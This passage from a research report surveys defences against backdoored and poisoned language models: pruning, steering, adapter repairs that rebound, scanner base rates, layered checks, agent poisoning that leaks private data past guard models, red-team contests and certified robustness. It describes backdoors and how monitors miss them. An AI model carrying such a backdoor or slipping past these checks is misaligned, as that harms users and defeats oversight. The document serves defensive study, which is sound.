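where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are thresholds. In some parts of the model, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. The program then shrinks the weights of the selected neurons or sets them to zero.

The team tested DeCNIP on six models, from Llama-2-7B-Chat up to a 70B version, and reports that the method cut attack success by more than 95% while changing 0.1% of neurons. The cut is relative, so a backdoor that worked 70% of the time would still work up to 3.5% of the time. The models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average.

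DeCNIP needs a string that acts like the trigger, though not necessarily the true trigger. Gradient searches for such a string often find jailbreaks instead, as Hughes and colleagues discovered in ToxScreen. Pruning the neurons behind a jailbreak may make the model safer but leave the backdoor in place. The search also looks for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, so the firm would have to redesign it to find strings that produce a false phone number.

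### Steering the model away from its backdoor

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 24, 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported a much less successful attempt. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations as it runs to push its behaviour one way without changing the weights.

One steering direction, derived from the six questions behind Anthropic's simple probe for sleeper agents, worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

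The probe had been good at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, so the failure shows that a direction can predict misbehaviour well without being useful for controlling it. This is consistent with the dummy-backdoor results, because Iwahana and colleagues retrained their models and knew the payload. But it makes a generic repair that users could apply to any downloaded model seem less likely. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Bouger and colleagues relied on such benchmarks when they concluded that unlearning did no harm.

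### When a repaired model relearns quickly

A repaired model may pass every test because the trigger no longer works, while most of the machinery behind the payload is still in its weights. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this on poisoned LoRA adapters. An adapter changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W = \beta BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices and $\beta$ is a constant. A common repair finds the direction $u_1$ in which the trigger most changes the layer's output, and removes it from $B$:

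$$B' = (I - u_1u_1^{\top})B$$

Removing one direction from $B$ reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. Finding that direction didn't require the trigger, since harmless endings such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction. But the repair leaves $A$ unchanged, so the adapter can still respond internally to the trigger, and a little training can restore the missing direction in $B$.

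Fu and Gao then trained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor had rebounded to between 91.7% and 100% with most of the existing repairs they tested, while a clean base model trained on the same examples was still at zero. After the second pass, the clean model had also reached 100%, so only the results from the first pass distinguish a suppressed backdoor from a newly learned one.

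Two of the repairs that rebounded had been published in the previous few weeks. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described one in *LoRA-Patch*. It takes less than 20 seconds to build, and they reported good results against five attacks on three models. The other was a projection method. Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, that it cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. When Fu and Gao reproduced that method, at least 91.7% of attacks succeeded after one pass. Fu and Gao's own repair removes six directions at once and adds some from a harmless adapter. It kept attack success near zero after the first pass and at 43% after the second. Those tests used small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

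The rebound is more likely to happen by accident than through an attack, since an attacker who can retrain the firm's model could plant a new backdoor anyway. If the firm repairs the assistant but misses a few of the contractor's transcripts, its next round of training could restore the backdoor from far fewer examples than it took to plant. The same weakness appears in attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for removing cybersecurity knowledge seemed only to hide it.

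### Testing the repair

The firm should begin with the requests that exposed the backdoor, then vary the trigger's wording and position. It should also test fragments of the trigger. In Li and colleagues' poisoned Llama model, "BadMagic" made the model comply with 70% of harmful requests, "BadMag" with 66% and "gic" with 32%. Some of this compliance may reflect weaker refusals in general, but a repair that blocked only the full word would be too narrow. If 300 varied prompts produce no false number, the firm can put the rate for prompts of that kind below about 1%.

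That result doesn't extend to other triggers. The contractor may have used a second product code, or a different payload that the script doesn't recognise. The trigger the firm found may also only approximate the real one, like the strings about pi that set off Jane Street's small puzzle model. Training the model to ignore an approximation could leave the real trigger working, and in *Sleeper Agents* this kind of adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their exact triggers. Another round of general probing is worth running, but finding nothing with the available tools is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a backdoor can be designed to evade detection, as one of those tested in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* was.

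The relearning test gives the firm some evidence about what is left in the weights. The firm trains private copies of the repaired assistant and the clean control on the same five poisoned examples, and compares them after each pass. If the repaired copy learns the false number much faster, the firm should retrain from the base model instead. If both learn at the same speed, the result is reassuring, but only about this backdoor.

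The firm also has to measure what the repair cost. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, recommend applying the same repair to a twin model that nobody poisoned. If $Q$ is a model's score and $\mathcal{D}$ is the repair, the cost to the twin is

$$c_{\text{clean}} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q\big(\mathcal{D}(\text{twin})\big)$$

In their main comparison on image classifiers, seven of eight repairs lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. Without a twin, a repair can seem harmless or even beneficial. Some of the poisoned models in a standard benchmark had not finished training properly, so repairs that involved more training raised their accuracy. For language models, *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its removal method left clean models' performance intact, which is reassuring for a firm that repairs a model on suspicion alone. The support firm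 can use its clean control as a rough twin and score written answers from the gold set before and after the repair.

Once the firm accepts a repaired or retrained assistant, it should keep the poisoned weights and the contractor's transcripts in restricted storage. If a customer's message later exposes another trigger, the firm can test that trigger on the old model to learn whether the backdoor is new or one that the repair missed.

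## How much the combined checks can establish

Suppose the support firm has retrained its assistant and runs every check again before putting it into service. Neither an alarm nor a full set of clean results would show for certain whether the assistant is poisoned. How far either result should change the firm's mind depends partly on how common poisoned models are.

### What an alarm means when poisoned models are rare

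Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a detection rate of 87.8% for fixed replies. If a scanner caught poisoned models at that rate and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a company that scanned 100,000 downloaded models would get these results.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | about 88 | 999 | about 1,087 |
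| Passed | about 12 | 98,901 | about 98,913 |

Only about 8% of the flagged models are poisoned. In general, if $b$ is the share of models that are poisoned, $s$ the share of those that the scanner catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\Pr(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that watches computers for intruders, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true of scanning for poisoned models. Catching every poisoned model would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

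The 1% false-alarm rate is an optimistic guess. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time, since $(1-0.21)^{13} \approx 0.05$. At a 21% rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would have to scan 299 clean models with no false alarms.

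The support firm's position is different because it already has a reason to be suspicious. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by $s/f$, which is 87.8 with these figures. If the firm thought there was a 20% chance that the contractor had planted something else, an alarm would raise that to 96% and a clean scan would lower it to 3%. Both percentages apply only if any backdoor the contractor planted is like the ones in the scanner's tests, and it may not be.

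If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a second alarm would raise the chance that the company's collection is poisoned from 8% to 89%. If both scanners react to the same harmless quirk, such as a standard greeting, the second alarm barely changes that chance.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent and overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails the others still work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always coincide, in which case ten techniques are no better than one.

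Real checks fall somewhere in between. *SAGE* (2026) gives a bound for the case where some shared cause, with probability at most $\gamma$, can defeat every check at once. If the checks are otherwise independent and check $j$ misses at most a share $m_j$ of backdoors, then

$$\Pr(\text{all miss}) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j m_j$$

Suppose the firm's data filter, trigger probe and gold set each miss 20% of backdoors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same backdoor 0.8% of the time. But if 5% of attacks can defeat every check, including any added later, the upper bound on the combined miss rate is 5.8%. A fourth check that also misses 20% lowers the bound only to 5.2%, and further checks can't bring it below 5%.

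An insider is one such shared cause. If the contractor cleans the transcripts, suggests the candidate triggers and writes the gold set's reference answers, the false phone number can get past all three checks, even if each performed well in other people's experiments. Giving these jobs to different people reduces $\gamma$, which would help the firm more than a better filter.

All three checks can also miss the same backdoor when everyone involved is honest. For example, a backdoor might make the assistant deny a refund whenever a customer mentions a death in the family. Each poisoned transcript describes the death in different words, so a filter that looks for repeated strings finds nothing. The trigger probe tries only product codes and dates. If one message in 5,000 mentions a bereavement, the 600 random messages in the gold set have only an 11% chance of including one. The checks would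 probably miss the backdoor because nobody at the firm thought to test for bereavement, and at a million messages a year it would affect about 200 customers.

Adding more checks of one kind is therefore a poor use of money. Draganov and colleagues built poison that survived eleven data-level defences, so a developer who had multiplied the eleven miss rates together would have greatly underestimated the risk. Using one language model to filter the data, score the probes and grade the gold set creates a similar problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests of checks on AI agents' actions. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions both missed 5.2% of them, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. By contrast, the errors of a judge and a set of fixed rules were close to independent.

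*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends barriers that depend on different physical signals, technologies or power sources. For the support firm, the script that compares phone numbers with the official list is a good equivalent, because it doesn't depend on guessing the trigger or on a model's judgement. The provenance record has no miss rate to multiply in the formula because, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out, hashes, signatures and records of origin don't establish that a system behaves safely.

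Independence is also hard to prove by experiment. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about programs that separate teams had written to back each other up. By the rule of three, confirming a joint miss rate below 0.8% would take about 375 poisoned models, each caught by at least one check. Confirming a rate below one in ten billion would take about 30 billion models.

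### Several defences against the same attacks

Most studies test one defence at a time on backdoors of the researchers' own design. *Malice in Agentland*, by a team from ServiceNow Research and three Canadian institutions, is more useful here because it tested several defences on one family of attacks. Every backdoor was designed to make the agent send a user's private data to an attacker's server. The team used τ-Bench, in which an agent serves retail or airline customers by calling software tools, and a 165-task version of WebArena, in which it uses websites. They considered three points where an attacker could enter the supply chain.

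| Point of attack | What the attacker controls | Poison used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the recorded examples | τ-Bench: 100 examples; WebArena: 454 | 97.1%; 99.1% |
| Base model | The weights that a developer downloads | Half of the training data for τ-Bench; a quarter for WebArena | Above 90%; 100%, both after clean fine-tuning |
| Environment | A tool or web page that an agent uses while recording examples | τ-Bench: 200 of 4,000 examples; WebArena: 1,242 of 54,000 | 100%; 91.7% |

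The success rate of attacks using poisoned training data jumped once there were enough poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. A filter that caught a fifth of the poisoned examples would therefore have nearly disabled an attack that used 100, but done almost nothing against one that used 200. Larger models were no safer. With 200 examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

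In environment poisoning, if a strong agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page while it records examples, a smaller agent trained on the recordings learns to obey them too. The team tested the smaller agents before this training to check that the effect was more than ordinary prompt injection, in which hidden text misleads an unpoisoned model. At that stage, the agents obeyed the hidden instructions in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks.

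The team then ran four safety models over the training data. The next table gives the share of poisoned examples each caught and, in brackets, the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Screening model | Poisoned data, WebArena | Poisoned data, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) |
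| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 69.3% (0%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples, the only good result, but the team argues that this still isn't enough. They say 372 were left, though a 69.3% catch rate would leave about 381. Either figure is above the 225 examples at which direct poisoning of WebArena data began to have any effect. But both are below the 454 that gave near-certain success, and the 225 came from a different trigger, so it is unclear how well the attack would have worked after filtering.

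By the team's count, the strictest filter would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench. That count may be too pessimistic, because GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged harmless personal details elsewhere in a poisoned conversation, and the team counted this as a miss. A developer who deleted every flagged conversation would have removed more of the poisoned examples, but also half the clean data.

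Safety models that monitored the agents at work did little better. Against directly poisoned agents, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall left the attack success rate at 100% on τ-Bench and lowered it from 100% to about 95% on WebArena. GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, caught every malicious action on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases. The full GPT-5 caught 29% and 23%. Testing GPT-5 mini only on web tasks would therefore not have revealed its complete failure on τ-Bench's customer service tasks.

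For the poisoned base models, the team tried a detector called Watch the Weights. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags any task on which the model's activations line up with those directions more strongly than usual. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones. An alarm would be almost no evidence of an attack, since it would multiply the odds of one by only 1.03 on τ-Bench and by 1 on WebArena. The team attributes the false alarms to the data used to set the normal range, which didn't resemble the test tasks closely enough. A developer with data closer to the test tasks might get a usable detector.

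Fine-tuning on recordings from the poisoned environment raised the agent's success on τ-Bench from 22.6% to 43.8%. A firm that counted only completed tasks would therefore have preferred the poisoned agent to the original.

Many of these failures seem to have a common cause. Sending data to a web address is normal for such agents, and only the context makes it malicious. A safety model that checks one step at a time will tend to miss it both in the training data and when the agent is in use. The team doesn't report how often all the defences missed the same example, so the joint miss rate is unknown, and estimating it by multiplying the separate rates would be hard to justify. A list of approved addresses would have blocked this payload regardless of context, but the team notes that an attacker could instead have the agent change permissions or email the data through an approved account.

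### Contests between attackers and defenders

A developer can estimate how often an attack would get past the combined defences, without multiplying the miss rates of the separate checks, by having someone attack all the defences at once and counting how often the attack succeeds. Forethought proposed a programme of such contests in January 2026, in what it called a rough research note. The note mainly addresses the risk that someone might poison a highly capable future AI system to give it a secret loyalty, which the system would then pass on to its successors.

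A red team tries to plant a backdoor or hidden goal in a model, and a blue team tries to detect it. The red team wins if its model passes the blue team's checks and then misbehaves in use. The blue team starts with the best current filters and audits and may not change them at first. If the red team can't beat them, the organisers give it more power. For example, they may let it insert large amounts of data at any time, practise against the blue team's methods, or inspect the model partway through training. Once an attack works, the red team must keep using it while the blue team improves its defence. If the blue team still can't win reliably, the organisers give it an extra security measure and the contest continues.

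Forethought describes three levels of company security for the contest. At the highest, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the trained model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. The middle level lacks the data record. At the lowest, the company only audits the model, and Forethought suspects this is where leading companies are now. Comparing the blue team's results at the top two levels would measure how many more attacks a defender catches by having the record, which none of the experiments on provenance records has measured.

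The contests would also show which attacks can beat the best current defences, and whether this changes as models become more capable. The insider study by LASR Labs resembled one round of such a contest, but its defenders didn't get to respond to the attacks that worked.

Forethought suggests that a secretly loyal model could be scored as a win for the red team if it outputs a simple string such as "I HATE YOU", so that researchers can study detection separately from harmful abilities. However, a fixed string is unusually easy to detect, and several scanners already work best on this kind of payload. Forethought also stresses that false positives matter because most training runs will not be poisoned. The organisers should therefore include clean models without telling the blue team which they are, or a blue team could win by flagging every model.

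If the blue team caught 59 attacks in a row, it could be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar attacks. That estimate might not hold for a real attacker, who might use a method that no red team had tried.

### A guarantee for a fixed number of poisoned examples

Certified robustness means training a system so that a limited number of poisoned examples provably can't change a particular answer. The developer doesn't have to find those examples, so the guarantee also covers kinds of poison that nobody has thought of. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this idea from classifiers to models that write text.

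The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by two at most. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the most popular token and the runner-up, then changing any $k$ examples can't alter the result as long as

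$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

With 500 models and a unanimous vote, $k$ can be as high as 249. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote.

This first guarantee, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability, is often stricter than necessary. It treats an answer that opens with "To" instead of "You" as a failure, although the difference may be harmless. Their second guarantee, validity, is that the attacker can't produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 260 models vote for one harmless answer, 240 for another and none for the harmful one. Changing ten votes might be enough to make the second harmless answer win, but the harmful one needs at least 167 changed votes, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the others.

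Longer answers need more work because each token depends on the ones before it, so the models have to agree on one token before they vote on the next. The guarantee for a whole phrase is only as strong as the weakest guarantee for any of its tokens. Voting on several tokens at once is faster, but the votes may be split among many slightly different phrases.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The support firm has the same number of transcripts, so the contractor's 250 would slightly exceed the number the guarantee covers. The firm would probably do better than the worst case, though. If it assigned transcripts to the parts at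 random, the contractor's 250 would reach only about 197 of the 500 models.

The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare it with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would probably have been more accurate, so it is unclear how much accuracy the system loses. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would bring the time back down but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

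Preference training gave much weaker guarantees. With 20 models, the method can never certify more than nine changed examples. At nine, it could rule out the first token of a chosen harmful answer for only 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. The figure rose to between 93% and 99% when Ghitu and Wicker certified groups of 100 prompts together, because an attacker has to spread the same nine changes over all of them. Certifying prompts in groups helps little against an attacker who cares about only one prompt.

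The voting system was also tested against a real backdoor, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and about 10% of the preference data poisoned. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut it to 5.7%. The guarantee didn't apply because that much poison almost certainly reached all 20 parts. The result is encouraging, but it is ordinary test evidence about one attack.

A clean test result is evidence against faults from any cause, but only on inputs like those tested. A certificate applies to a single prompt and covers every possible way of poisoning up to $k$ examples. Certificates for the whole gold set would therefore provide no information about a message that contains the trigger, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems they have not solved. If the firm could afford to run hundreds of models, it could compute a new certificate for each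 live message and send any answer decided by a narrow vote to an employee.

Even then, the certificate would show only that a few poisoned transcripts had not decided the answer. It can't show that the answer is correct, and it covers only the data the firm divided up. All 500 models start from the same base model, so if that model already contained a working backdoor, they could all vote for the payload, and the unanimous vote would produce the strongest possible certificate.
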